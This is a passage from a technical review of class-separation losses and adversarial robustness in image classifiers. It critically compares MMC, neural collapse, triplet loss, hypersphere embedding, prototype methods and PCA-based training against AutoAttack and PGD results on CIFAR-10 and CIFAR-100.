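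"Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness" proves that feature density falls towards zero as the loss does, but only when the classes have different spreads, which excludes ordinary cross-entropy. For ordinary cross-entropy, it concludes only that the loss does not control density directly. The argument that higher density leads to robustness is weaker still. Schmidt and colleagues' result concerns the number of different training images, and moving the features of existing images closer together adds no new ones. A network could map every training image of a cat to a single point, giving unlimited density, and still map a slightly altered cat image to the dog center.

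### Pang and colleagues' experiments

The main tests used ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10. These are the results at 8/255 under 50-step PGD, with adversarial training on untargeted PGD examples in the last two rows:

| Training | Clean | Targeted PGD | Untargeted PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9% | at most 1% | 3.6% |
| 2018 loss | 92.4% | at most 1% | 9.7% |
| MMC, random center directions | 92.3% | 20.9% | 18.4% |
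| MMC | 92.7% | 26.6% | 24.8% |
| Adversarial, cross-entropy | 80.9% | 69.4% | 53.9% |
| Adversarial, MMC | 81.8% | 70.1% | 55.0% |

Placing the centers in random directions gave about two thirds of the gain under untargeted PGD. In a high-dimensional space, most pairs of random directions are nearly perpendicular, and ten simplex centers are only 96° apart, so the two arrangements are similar.

Even on these figures, the gains from MMC and adversarial training overlap almost completely. MMC raised untargeted robust accuracy by 21.2 points under ordinary training but by 1.1 points under adversarial training, an interaction of −20.1 points. The gain was larger when adversarial training used targeted examples, from 47.8% with cross-entropy to 53.5% with MMC. The gap between those two networks was much wider at 16/255, twice the training budget, where accuracy was 16.0% with cross-entropy and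 45.1% with MMC. Either MMC extends robustness well beyond the training budget, or the attack worked poorly against it.

Other results already suggested that ordinary training with MMC gave little robustness. The untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average L2 change of 0.17, up from 0.07 with cross-entropy but only about a third of the usual L2 budget of 0.5. Adversarial training with cross-entropy raised the change needed to between 0.63 and 0.68. MMC did raise accuracy under random noise from 52.0% to 69.3%. That gain can't be explained by a gradient attack failing, but random noise is a much weaker test than an attack.

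Pang and colleagues checked for gradient masking by increasing PGD to 200 steps, which did not lower accuracy further, and by running the gradient-free SPSA attack with larger samples for each gradient estimate. Accuracy under SPSA fell from 57% with 128 samples to 41% with 4,096 and 37% with 8,192. They interpreted this as convergence towards the white-box result and as evidence against masking. But accuracy was still falling at the largest sample size, and agreement between two attacks is weak evidence if both optimise an unsuitable loss.

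They also adapted PGD to their defence. The untargeted version moves the features as far as possible from their own center, and the targeted version moves them towards the center of a chosen wrong class. The network picks the class with the nearest center, so the untargeted version can favour a move that fails over one that succeeds. In the three-class example, suppose a cat's features start at the cat center, (10, 0). Moving them to (20, 0) raises the loss to 50, but the cat center is still the nearest. Moving them to (2, 4) makes the dog center nearer, so the attack succeeds even though the loss rises only to 40.

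### Matching the attack to the decision rule

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested the defence in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The defence computes logits from distances to the centers, and they found the largest logit near 0 and the others near −200. These values differ so much because features at their own center are at a squared distance of 222 from each of the other nine centers. A gap that large makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish in 32-bit arithmetic. But dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%, so the scale of the logits was not the whole problem.

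They then ignored the softmax and the theory behind the loss and considered only how the network answers. It picks the nearest center, so an attacker should bring the features close to a wrong one. For each wrong class $t$ in turn, they minimised

$$\|\phi(x')-\mu_t\|_2^2$$

and counted the attack as successful if any target worked. This left less than 0.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 0.031. The general principle is that an attack's objective should measure progress towards a different answer under the rule the model actually uses. A change of training loss does not by itself call for a complicated attack, but it does mean that the standard attack loss may no longer fit.

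Tramèr and colleagues write that the original evaluation contained no adaptive attacks and maximised cross-entropy. Pang and colleagues' published paper contradicts this, and its targeted objective is the same as the one above apart from a constant factor. The most likely reason for the different results is the number of targets. Pang and colleagues describe one target label per picture, and this attack failed on 26.6% of pictures. If nine targets each failed independently at that rate, all nine would fail on about one picture in 150,000. The failures are not independent in practice, but trying every class still gives the attacker many more chances.

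### AutoAttack results

Croce and Hein tested two MMC networks on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, one trained ordinarily and one trained adversarially. The reference is Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which uses cross-entropy.

| Attack | MMC, ordinary training | MMC, adversarial training | Mądry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.52% | 80.89% | 87.14% |
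| APGD-CE | 89.48% | 57.07% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 35.82% | 49.73% | 53.10% |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 0.00% | 43.50% | 44.28% |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 0.00% | 43.48% | 44.04% |
| Originally reported | 31.4% | 55.0% | 47.04% |

On the network with ordinary training, the cross-entropy attack barely worked, but accuracy was 54 percentage points lower under the gradient-free Square Attack, a clear sign of gradient masking. The targeted DLR attack fooled the network on every image. It suits this defence's decision rule, although Croce and Hein did not design it for this defence. When all centers have the same length, the logit of a wrong class $t$ minus the logit of the true class $y$ is proportional to $(\mu_t-\mu_y)^\top\phi(x)$, which is positive exactly when the features are nearer to the wrong center than to the true one. DLR is also unaffected by the scale of the logits.

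Some masking remained after adversarial training. APGD-CE overestimated the MMC network's final robust accuracy by 13.6 points, compared with 0.7 for Mądry and colleagues' network. MMC was 12 points ahead under that attack alone, but half a point behind under all four attacks.

This comparison is not controlled, because the adversarially trained MMC network is a ResNet-32, Mądry and colleagues' is a much larger WideResNet-34-10, and the training recipes also differ. The smaller network nearly matches the larger one, which could mean that the loss helped. The proper control is a ResNet-32 trained adversarially with cross-entropy. Pang and colleagues had one that scored 53.9% under their own PGD test, but Croce and Hein did not attack it. If it lost only three points under AutoAttack, as Mądry and colleagues' network did, it would keep about 51%, and MMC would have made adversarial training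 worse. But the 53.9% may be an overestimate, so the effect of MMC on adversarial training remains unknown.

### Neural collapse

Ordinary training turns out to produce much the same geometry by itself. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training networks with cross-entropy after they had stopped making mistakes on the training pictures. They trained 480 networks, covering seven datasets and three types of architecture, and found four changes that they named neural collapse:

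- The features of each class gather ever more tightly around their average.
- The class averages, measured from the average of all features, approach equal lengths and a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$ between every pair, which is the simplex again.
- The final layer's weight vectors line up with those class averages.
- The network's answer increasingly agrees with the nearest class average.

This counts against the claim that cross-entropy leaves features thinly spread. The features may still move outwards during training, but the spread within a class shrinks relative to the distance between classes. Late in training, cross-entropy approaches an arrangement that MMC imposes from the first step.

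Papyan and colleagues also proved that the simplex is the best arrangement when small Gaussian noise disturbs the features and the centers have limited length. They knew of no earlier derivation of it from a relevant optimisation problem, but Pang, Du and Zhu had produced one two years before with nearly the same model. Theorists have since derived the simplex from several other models, which *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* (2026) reviews. However, *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that deep models with regularisation can favour arrangements of lower dimension over the simplex.

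### Whether collapse brings robustness

Papyan and colleagues believed that collapse made networks more robust. They attacked 100 test pictures per network with DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and divided the size of that change by the size of the picture. This ratio rose by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245 between the first epoch without training errors and the last epoch. The mean is about ten times the median, so a few of the 21 combinations of dataset and architecture account for most of the gain. The ratio can also rise because DeepFool got worse at finding small changes, since it gives only an upper limit on the smallest one. They argued from theory that a simplex keeps the final layer from amplifying noise unevenly, but an adversarial change grows in the earlier layers before it reaches the final one.

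Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, trained VGG and ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs, long enough for collapse, and then attacked them with ten steps of PGD at 8/255. Random noise of similar size hardly disturbed the simplex, but PGD reduced accuracy to zero. The features of the attacked pictures moved almost exactly into the direction of a wrong class's center instead of scattering between the classes, although the attack was designed only to lower confidence in the right class. A targeted attack that pushed each class toward the next one in a ring succeeded on all pictures.

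The simplex is therefore not enough for robustness, and Su and colleagues found that it isn't necessary either. TRADES produces robust networks, but their features formed no simplex. Under Mądry and colleagues' form of adversarial training, the features of both clean and attacked training pictures collapsed, and their class averages formed the same simplex. The measured departure from collapse was about ten times as large with TRADES.

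The theory of neural collapse could hardly have predicted these results. Many of its derivations treat the features as free variables that the optimiser can place anywhere, so they don't include an input picture that an attacker could change. MMC has a similar gap because, like center loss and prototype loss, it constrains only the features of the training pictures. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse fails even on clean test data, and that stronger collapse in training sometimes accompanies worse test performance. Su and colleagues found a larger failure on test pictures after adversarial training.

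Their results for earlier layers suggest that much of the damage happens late in the network. When they classified attacked images by the nearest class average in an early layer of an ordinary network, about 40% of the answers were right, compared with none at the output. But the attack targeted the output, so the 40% measures how poorly the attack transfers to early layers. An attack aimed at the early-layer classifier would probably do better.

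Researchers still disagree about which geometry to enforce. *3D-ANC* (2025) uses the simplex to make 3D point cloud recognition more robust. *CCAR* (2026) argues that the simplex spreads information about every class over all the features, and instead gives each class its own block of features. This leaves nearly empty regions that are meant to absorb adversarial changes, which would work only if an attacker could not push the features across them.

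## Class separation combined with adversarial training

Prototype conformity loss and MMC separate the features of clean training pictures, but networks trained with them on clean pictures alone kept at most 0.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adversarial training produces attacked pictures at every step, so a separation loss can act on their features too. Networks trained this way keep roughly 47 to 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but nearly all of that robustness comes from the adversarial training. In the best-matched comparisons, separation added at most about one percentage point of accuracy, and in one case accuracy fell by almost a point.

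### What attacked pictures add

A loss on clean pictures does not stop the network's features from changing steeply right next to a training picture. Suppose a cat picture and a dog picture differ by 100 colour levels, and on the straight line between them the network's single feature jumps from 0 to 10 at 3 levels from the cat. An attacker who can change the picture by up to 8 levels could then easily make the network classify the cat as a dog.

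Adversarial training trains the network on the highest-loss image that PGD finds within 8 levels of each training image. This penalises the jump at 3 levels and pushes it more than 8 levels away from either image, where the feature can still change just as steeply. Adversarial training therefore limits how much the network amplifies small changes near the training images, but not everywhere.

A separation loss on attacked features makes this limit explicit. Suppose it keeps every permitted version of a picture within a distance $r$ of its class center:

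$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\phi(x+\delta) - c_y\|_2 \le r$$

The clean picture's features also lie within $r$ of the center, so no permitted change can move them by more than $2r$. If the network picks the nearest center, and the closest other center is at distance $D$, the label cannot change as long as $r < D/2$. Mustafa and colleagues' guarantee relied on a similar condition, but their loss on clean pictures did not limit $r$.

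In practice, training enforces the condition only at the pictures that PGD finds around training pictures. Cross-entropy on attacked pictures also has much of the same effect, which leaves less for a separation term to add. If the highest loss within the budget is below log 2, about 0.69, the true class has more than half the probability at every permitted picture, so no adversarial example exists.

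Training can limit the stretching without using attacks. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, add Gaussian noise to training pictures and penalise the network if the features move by more than a chosen multiple $L$ of the noise. Where that limit holds, their theorem gives a harmless range of $m/L$, the same as the earlier bound without a preprocessor. On MNIST, their network kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.20, while the accuracy of networks without the penalty collapsed. Random noise takes little compute to generate, but it rarely points in the worst direction. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network keeps 88.50% accuracy under AutoAttack at the larger budget of 0.3.

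### A triplet loss with an attacked anchor

Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, first plotted where PGD moves the features. In an undefended network, attacked pictures of trucks landed in the middle of the cluster of birds. With adversarial training, most still landed there. Mao and colleagues therefore added a triplet loss, which pulls an anchor picture towards a picture of its own class and pushes it away from a picture of another class. They used an attacked picture as the anchor. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training* (2019) had combined triplet loss with adversarial training a few months earlier.

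With an attacked anchor $a'$, a clean picture $p$ of the same class and a clean picture $n$ of another class, the loss is

$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}}(a',y) + \lambda_1 \max\big(0,\; M + d(a',p) - d(a',n)\big) + \lambda_2\big(\|\phi(a')\|_2 + \|\phi(p)\|_2 + \|\phi(n)\|_2\big)$$

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{|\phi(u)^\top\phi(v)|}{\|\phi(u)\|_2\,\|\phi(v)\|_2}$$

The last term of the loss keeps the feature vectors short. The distance $d$ depends only on the angle between two feature vectors. On CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues set $\lambda_1 = 2$, $\lambda_2 = 0.001$ and the margin $M = 0.03$. They also added a second triplet term that uses another image from the anchor's class.

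Suppose the features of an attacked cat image have a cosine similarity of 0.90 with another cat's and 0.88 with a dog's. The distances, which are one minus the cosine, are 0.10 and 0.12. With a margin of 0.03, the triplet term is 0.03 + 0.10 − 0.12 = 0.01. Once the cosine with the dog drops to 0.87, the term reaches zero and has no further effect.

Most pictures of other classes already satisfy such a small margin and would contribute nothing to training. Mao and colleagues therefore search a batch of 500 clean pictures and use as the negative the picture from another class that is closest to the anchor. Searching the whole training set would take too long, and extremely close negatives can also slow learning.

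They tested these choices on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using 20-step PGD from one random start and from 20:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 87.14% | 45.72% | 45.21% |
| Triplet loss, random negative | 81.02% | 49.94% | 45.55% |
| Triplet loss, clean anchor and attacked positive | 86.19% | 49.70% | 49.15% |
| Triplet loss as proposed | 86.21% | 51.59% | 50.03% |

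With random negatives, the gain over adversarial training falls from 4.2 points to 0.3 when PGD uses more starts. Swapping the roles of the clean and attacked images lowers accuracy by 1.9 points with one start and 0.9 points with 20.

Mao and colleagues also varied the number of pictures searched for a negative and concluded that 500 to 1,000 works best. But accuracy under single-start PGD stayed between 50.2% and 51.2% for every size from 250 to 2,000. The 500-picture network in this comparison scored 50.46%, while their main network, with the same stated batch size, scored 51.59%, and the two networks' clean accuracy differed by two points. Differences of about a point between batch sizes could therefore come from variation between training runs.

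### Does the triplet loss deserve the credit?

Under AutoAttack, Mao and colleagues' network had 47.41% accuracy, compared with 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network. This lead of 3.4 points is smaller than the 4.8 that Mao and colleagues reported. The lead was 4.9 points under APGD-CE but 3.2 under targeted APGD-DLR, so part of the advantage was specific to attacks that maximise cross-entropy loss.

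The two networks have the same wide ResNet design, but their training probably differed. Mao and colleagues say they followed Mądry and colleagues' settings. They trained with batches of 50, lowered the learning rate after 50,000 steps and stopped at 55,000. Their baseline's clean accuracy, 87.14%, exactly matches that of the published network that Croce and Hein tested, which suggests that Mao and colleagues used that network instead of training a new one with their own schedule. The stopping point matters because robust accuracy often peaks early in adversarial training and then declines, as *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2025) describes.

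Training details alone can account for a difference this large. *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2025) applied ordinary adversarial training, without any separation loss, to a much smaller ResNet-18. The network kept 48.20% accuracy under AutoAttack, more than either wide network.

Mao and colleagues' results on a small convolutional network may be a better guide, since they probably had to train both versions themselves. The triplet loss raised that network's accuracy from 34.83% to 35.38% under 20-step PGD, and from 33.17% to 33.27% under Carlini-Wagner. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it raised accuracy by 1.2 points under PGD with 20 starts but lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 3.9 points. The Tiny ImageNet network trained with the triplet loss also had extra training, because Mao and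 colleagues started from the adversarially trained network.

The triplet loss changed the features only slightly on CIFAR-10. Mao and colleagues measured the average distance between adversarial images that fooled the network and clean images of the wrong class, then divided it by the average distance among those clean images. The triplet loss raised this ratio from 1.053 to 1.093, so successful adversarial images were still almost as close to the wrong class as its own members were to one another.

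### Hypersphere embedding

A final layer that compares only directions prevents a network from lowering its loss by lengthening features. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, scale both the features and the weight vector of each class to length 1, so each logit becomes the cosine of the angle between them. During training, they also subtract a margin $M$ from the correct class's cosine and multiply all the logits by a constant $s$:

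$$\cos\theta_k = \frac{w_k^\top\phi(x)}{\|w_k\|_2\,\|\phi(x)\|_2}$$

$$L_{\mathrm{HE}} = -\log\frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - M)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - M)} + \sum_{k\neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_k}}$$

The CIFAR-10 experiments use $s = 15$ and $M = 0.2$. If a picture of a cat has cosines of 0.6 with cat, 0.5 with dog and 0 with ship, the network classifies it correctly. Without the margin, the loss would be 0.20. With the margin, the cat cosine counts as only 0.4 and the loss is 1.70, so training keeps widening the gap between the cat and dog cosines. Unlike MMC, the method lets the network learn the class directions.

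Pang and colleagues explain why this should help adversarial training in particular. Without offsets, the difference between two logits is

$$z_y - z_k = \|w_y - w_k\|_2\,\|\phi(x)\|_2\cos\theta_{yk}$$

where $\theta_{yk}$ is the angle between the features and $w_y - w_k$. Only the cosine can change the sign, so an attack wastes effort when it changes the length of the features. Normalising the features directs every step towards the decision boundary. On an ordinary network, two PGD steps left 50.37% accuracy with the usual attack loss and 33.75% when the attack normalised the features.

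Normalising the features also affects which pictures the network learns from. Without normalisation, training can keep lowering the loss on easy pictures by lengthening their features. Normalisation removes that option, and because a cosine cannot exceed 1, easy pictures soon contribute little and the attacked ones dominate. Normalising the weights keeps the weight vectors from oscillating in length, which can happen because untargeted attacks tend to turn dogs into cats more often than into planes.

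Pang and colleagues added hypersphere embedding (HE) to three forms of adversarial training: Mądry and colleagues' version, adversarial logit pairing (ALP) and TRADES. ALP also penalises differences between the logits of clean and attacked pictures, and TRADES penalises differences between their predicted probabilities. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. The feature attack acts on the features directly.

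| Attack | Mądry | Mądry + HE | ALP | ALP + HE | TRADES | TRADES + HE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 53.97% | 59.36% | 52.29% | 57.69% | 56.48% | 62.02% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 51.63% | 57.59% | 50.13% | 51.78% | 54.84% | 60.75% |
| Feature attack | 52.38% | 52.88% | 49.55% | 48.64% | 55.09% | 58.13% |
| FAB | 51.23% | 54.45% | 50.54% | 51.86% | 53.58% | 53.50% |

Gains of more than five points under 20-step PGD mostly disappear under other attacks. For Mądry and colleagues' form of adversarial training, Pang and colleagues also ran PGD on the training loss, including its scale and margin. After 500 steps, accuracy was 52.54% instead of 57.59%. When each network is scored by its lowest result under any of these attacks, HE raises the score of Mądry and colleagues' form by 1.3 points, lowers ALP's by 0.9 and barely changes TRADES's.

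The missing scale probably explains why ordinary PGD performed so poorly. The gradient of cross-entropy weights each wrong class in proportion to its probability. Suppose the correct class has a cosine of 0.8, its closest rival 0.6 and eight other classes 0. Without the scale, the rival receives only 19% of the weight on wrong classes, and the rest goes to classes the attack is unlikely to reach. With a scale of 15, the rival receives 99.9%.

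This also casts doubt on Pang and colleagues' test of the separate components. Under 20-step PGD, normalising only the features gained 0.5 points and normalising only the weights gained nothing, but doing both gained 5.0. Because only the combination restricts the logits to cosines, which weakens the attack, the larger gain may not reflect a strongly positive interaction.

Pang and colleagues report accuracies of 53.16% and 53.74% under AutoAttack for two wide networks with HE, but they did not train matching networks without it. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 with and without HE. On CIFAR-10, HE lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.20% to 47.29% and clean accuracy from 83.78% to 80.28%. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 24.98% to 25.73%. They used Pang and colleagues' values of $s$ and $M$, which may not suit a smaller network. *Improving Adversarial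 Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-based Regularizations* (2023) adds two loss terms on the angles, on the grounds that existing forms of adversarial training do not use them.

### Prototypes that also serve as weights

Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues compared these methods with their own, Adversarial Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes (Adv-DPNP). Each class has one learned vector $c_k$ of length $\alpha = 40$, which serves as both its center and its weight vector. The logit is $c_k^\top\phi(x)/\alpha$. Because all the vectors have the same length, the class with the largest logit also has the nearest center. This removes a weakness in Mustafa and colleagues' guarantee, where the final layer could place its boundary away from the midpoint between two centers.

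For a clean picture $x_i$ and its attacked version $x'_i$, the loss is

$$L = \lambda_N L_N + \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[P(x_i) + P(x'_i) + \lambda_D \sum_k p_k(x_i)\log\frac{p_k(x_i)}{p_k(x'_i)}\Big]$$

$$P(x) = L_{\mathrm{CE}}(x,y) + \frac{\lambda_P}{2}\|\phi(x) - c_y\|_2^2$$

The term $P$ combines cross-entropy with center loss and applies to both the clean and attacked versions of each picture. On attacked pictures, it penalises the distance $r$, which a loss on clean pictures alone does not constrain. The sum over $k$ keeps the predicted probabilities for the two versions similar, as TRADES does.

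$L_N$ does not use the images. It pushes each center away from the nearest other center by rewarding the square root of the gap between them in every coordinate. The push is stronger when centers are close, because the slope of the square root falls from 0.5 at a gap of 1 to 0.125 at a gap of 16.

The centers learn only from clean pictures, so that attacks cannot drag them towards the wrong classes.

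Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues trained every method on a ResNet-18 with ten-step PGD and tested it at 8/255:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 83.78% | 48.20% | 57.91% | 24.98% |
| With HE | 80.28% | 47.29% | 57.11% | 25.73% |
| TRADES | 81.38% | 49.00% | 57.99% | 25.06% |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.63% | 49.18% | 59.77% | 25.39% |

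Adv-DPNP beats ordinary adversarial training by 1.0 point on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 points on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. TRADES is arguably the fairer baseline because, like Adv-DPNP, it penalises differences between clean and attacked predictions. Adv-DPNP leads TRADES by only 0.2 and 0.3 points under AutoAttack, but by 3.3 and 1.8 points in clean accuracy.

Adv-DPNP's advantage over ordinary adversarial training does not clearly grow at smaller perturbation budgets. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, it leads by 0.5 points at both 2/255 and 4/255, and by 0.2 points at 6/255. It leads by 0.9 points on clean images, so better ordinary classification could account for much of its lead under attack.

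Gradient masking does not seem to be a particular problem for Adv-DPNP. Running PGD for 500 steps instead of 20 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than a point, and attacking the full training loss instead of cross-entropy lowered it by 0.3 points. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 4.5 points lower than under 20-step PGD for Adv-DPNP, and 4.6 points lower for ordinary adversarial training.

The feature geometry changed far more than the robustness. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues divided the distance from each center to the nearest other center by the average distance between attacked features and their own center. On CIFAR-10, this ratio rose from 0.61 with ordinary adversarial training to 1.62 with Adv-DPNP. It also rose to 1.10 with HE, although robust accuracy fell. The condition $r < D/2$ requires a ratio above 2 for every attacked version of a picture, and even Adv-DPNP does not reach that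 on average.

### Removing the nearest class

Singh and colleagues proposed another way to separate classes during adversarial training. For each picture, they find the closest example of a different class in the batch and aim to remove whatever the two have in common. With $z$ for the picture's logits and $z^*$ for those of its neighbour, the correction is

$$\tilde z = z - \lambda\frac{z^\top z^*}{\|z\|_2^2}\,z$$

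As written, this formula subtracts a multiple of $z$ from $z$, which only rescales the logits and does not remove a shared direction. Singh and colleagues set $\lambda = 0.001$, so the correction multiplies $z$ by 0.999 when the two sets of logits are nearly equal.

Singh and colleagues add this correction to MART, a form of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified images, and report that accuracy under AutoAttack rises from 47.49% to 49.14% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For the larger WideResNet-34-10, it rises only from 51.10% to 51.33%. Such a small rescaling seems unlikely to separate the classes, so the gains probably have another cause. They also take the baseline results from earlier publications, although they describe the training procedure as consistent across methods.

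Results for the same method can differ by a similar amount. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues trained their own ResNet-18 with MART and reached 48.18%, 0.7 points above the baseline Singh and colleagues quote. Unrelated changes to training also bring gains of this size. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) reports improvements of 0.4 to 2.2 points over the best competing method under AutoAttack on three datasets.

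### Gains from more data and larger networks

Larger networks and more training data have helped much more. In Singh and colleagues' figures, moving from a ResNet-18 to a WideResNet-34-10 raises TRADES's accuracy under attack from 49.37% to 52.94%, and MART gains a similar 3.6 points. The strongest CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests, which also learned from a large set of unlabelled images, reached 59.53%, compared with 53.08% for a TRADES network trained without them.

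By 2023, the best result had reached about 70%, with *Auto-ART* (2026) listing a network from that year at 70.69%. Bartoldson and colleagues raised the figure to 73.71% in 2024 by scaling up the network and its synthetic training data. The RobustBench list that *VanillaBench* used in July 2026 has 98 robust models for this setting, none of them published after 2024. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with more scaling, partly because some attacked pictures also fool people.

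Bartoldson and colleagues' network scores more than 25 points higher than a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training. This comparison ignores computation, and separation requires much less of it. Adding HE to a fast form of adversarial training increased Pang and colleagues' training time from 11.38 to 11.48 minutes. Mao and colleagues' search for negatives adds more time, increasing each training step from 1.8 to 2.7 seconds. A dependable gain of one point would justify the time HE adds, but none of these separation methods has shown one on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

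Su and colleagues' work on neural collapse suggests why more varied training data may help more than class separation. Mądry and colleagues' form of adversarial training already collapses the features of attacked training images, so a loss that separates those images further has little left to improve. The features of attacked test images do not collapse, and most of the remaining errors under attack seem to come from this difference between training and test behaviour, which more varied training images can reduce.

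## Class separation combined with preprocessed images

Few experiments have tested Smith's conjecture that class-separation losses combine well with methods that remove non-robust image features. The most informative one pairs MMC with a filter on the training images. Under 50-step PGD on CIFAR-10, MMC kept 9.2% accuracy alone and 29.2% with the filter. Stronger attacks reduce the accuracy of MMC alone to zero, so this attack was too weak to show how robust the combination is.

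### Gradients that leave the image manifold

*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) starts from the data manifold, the surface on which natural images are assumed to lie. Most combinations of an image's 3,072 colour values look like static, so photographs occupy only a thin part of the space. Training loss and test accuracy depend only on a network's outputs on that surface. Two networks can give the same outputs everywhere on the surface but different outputs just off it, where adversarial examples usually lie.

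Ideally, the gradient of the network's prediction would run along the surface, so that a small step off the surface would not change the prediction. Li and colleagues propose that in ordinary networks the gradient is nearly perpendicular to the surface, which they call gradient leaking. The decision boundary then runs almost parallel to the surface, and a short step off the surface crosses the boundary.

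They approximate the surface with a flat one, using principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the training images vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ are the eigenvectors of the images' covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance along $v_i$. The share of a gradient $g$ that lies in the first $d$ directions is

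$$\alpha_d = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{d}(g^\top v_i)^2}{\|g\|_2^2}$$

On CIFAR-10, the first 300 directions contain 96.85% of the images' variation but only 4% of the gradient of an ordinary DenseNet. If that network kept only the part of its gradient inside these directions, the nearest boundary would be about $1/\sqrt{0.04} = 5$ times as far away.

### Changing the training images

Li and colleagues replace each training image $x$ with

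$$x' = \bar x + \sum_{i=1}^{d} a_i v_i + \sum_{i=d+1}^{d+m} c\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,\xi_i v_i, \qquad a_i = v_i^\top(x-\bar x)$$

where $\bar x$ is the average image and each $\xi_i$ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The first sum keeps the image's components in the main $d$ directions and discards the others. The second adds noise in the next $m$ directions. With $m = 10$ and $c = 10$, the noise covers ten directions and is ten times as large as the natural variation there.

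Suppose pictures had only two coordinates, with cats at (−3, −0.1) and dogs at (3, 0.1). A network could separate them with a horizontal boundary that a change of 0.1 would cross. Setting the second coordinate to zero in training leaves only the first to learn from. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the second coordinate has a stronger effect, because a horizontal boundary would misclassify about half the pictures. Training therefore turns the boundary towards the vertical, and an attacker needs a change of 3 to cross a vertical boundary.

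Li and colleagues leave the image unchanged at test time, so an attacker can compute ordinary gradients through the whole system. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about filters that clean an image before classification.

### The preprocessing alone

Li and colleagues first tested the method with cross-entropy. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack and report the average L2 size of the smallest change it found:

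| Training | DenseNet, clean | DenseNet, change needed | Wide-ResNet, clean | Wide-ResNet, change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 94.1% | 0.090 | 90.9% | 0.113 |
| 800 directions | 93.0% | 0.160 | 90.3% | 0.193 |
| 800 directions and noise | 91.2% | 0.208 | 89.5% | 0.251 |
| 300 directions | 88.3% | 0.256 | 86.3% | 0.308 |
| 300 directions and noise | 83.5% | 0.308 | 80.9% | 0.320 |
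| TRADES | 78.8% | 0.664 | 80.6% | 0.725 |

Most of the gain comes from discarding directions. On the Wide-ResNet with 300 directions, adding noise lowers clean accuracy by 5.3 points and increases the change needed to fool the network by only 0.012. Li and colleagues did not test noise without the projection, so its separate effect is unknown. Their face recognition results, in the supplementary material, follow a similar pattern. Projecting the training faces onto 1,200 directions raised the change needed from 0.623 to 1.239, and adding noise raised it to 1.410, while errors on clean faces rose from 14.9% to 22.9%.

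On DenseNet, the method turned the gradient, raising the share of it that lies in the first 300 directions from 4% to 94%. The TRADES model reached only 42% but was more than twice as hard to fool, mainly because its gradient was much shorter. The gradient's direction therefore explains only part of robustness.

The average change needed to fool a model also doesn't determine its robust accuracy. If half the images need a change of 0.1 and half need 0.9, the average is 0.5 and half the images survive a budget of 0.4. If every image needs 0.39, none survive that budget. The median is more useful here because it gives the change that is enough to fool the model on half the images. The best DenseNet had a median of 0.265, so an attacker with the usual L2 budget of 0.5 could fool it on at least half the images.

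### Adding the Max-Mahalanobis center loss

For the combination, Li and colleagues dropped the noise and only projected the training images, to 500 or 300 directions. They switched to PGD with an L∞ budget and measured robust accuracy. These are the results at 8/255:

| Training | Clean | Untargeted, 10 steps | Untargeted, 50 steps | Targeted, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.5% | 3.9% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
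| Cross-entropy, projected images | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| MMC | 92.5% | 25.6% | 9.2% | 26.9% |
| MMC, 500 directions | 90.3% | 42.5% | 24.9% | 41.4% |
| MMC, 300 directions | 87.9% | 43.9% | 29.2% | 41.0% |
| Adversarial training, cross-entropy | 84.0% | 50.5% | 48.9% | 66.6% |
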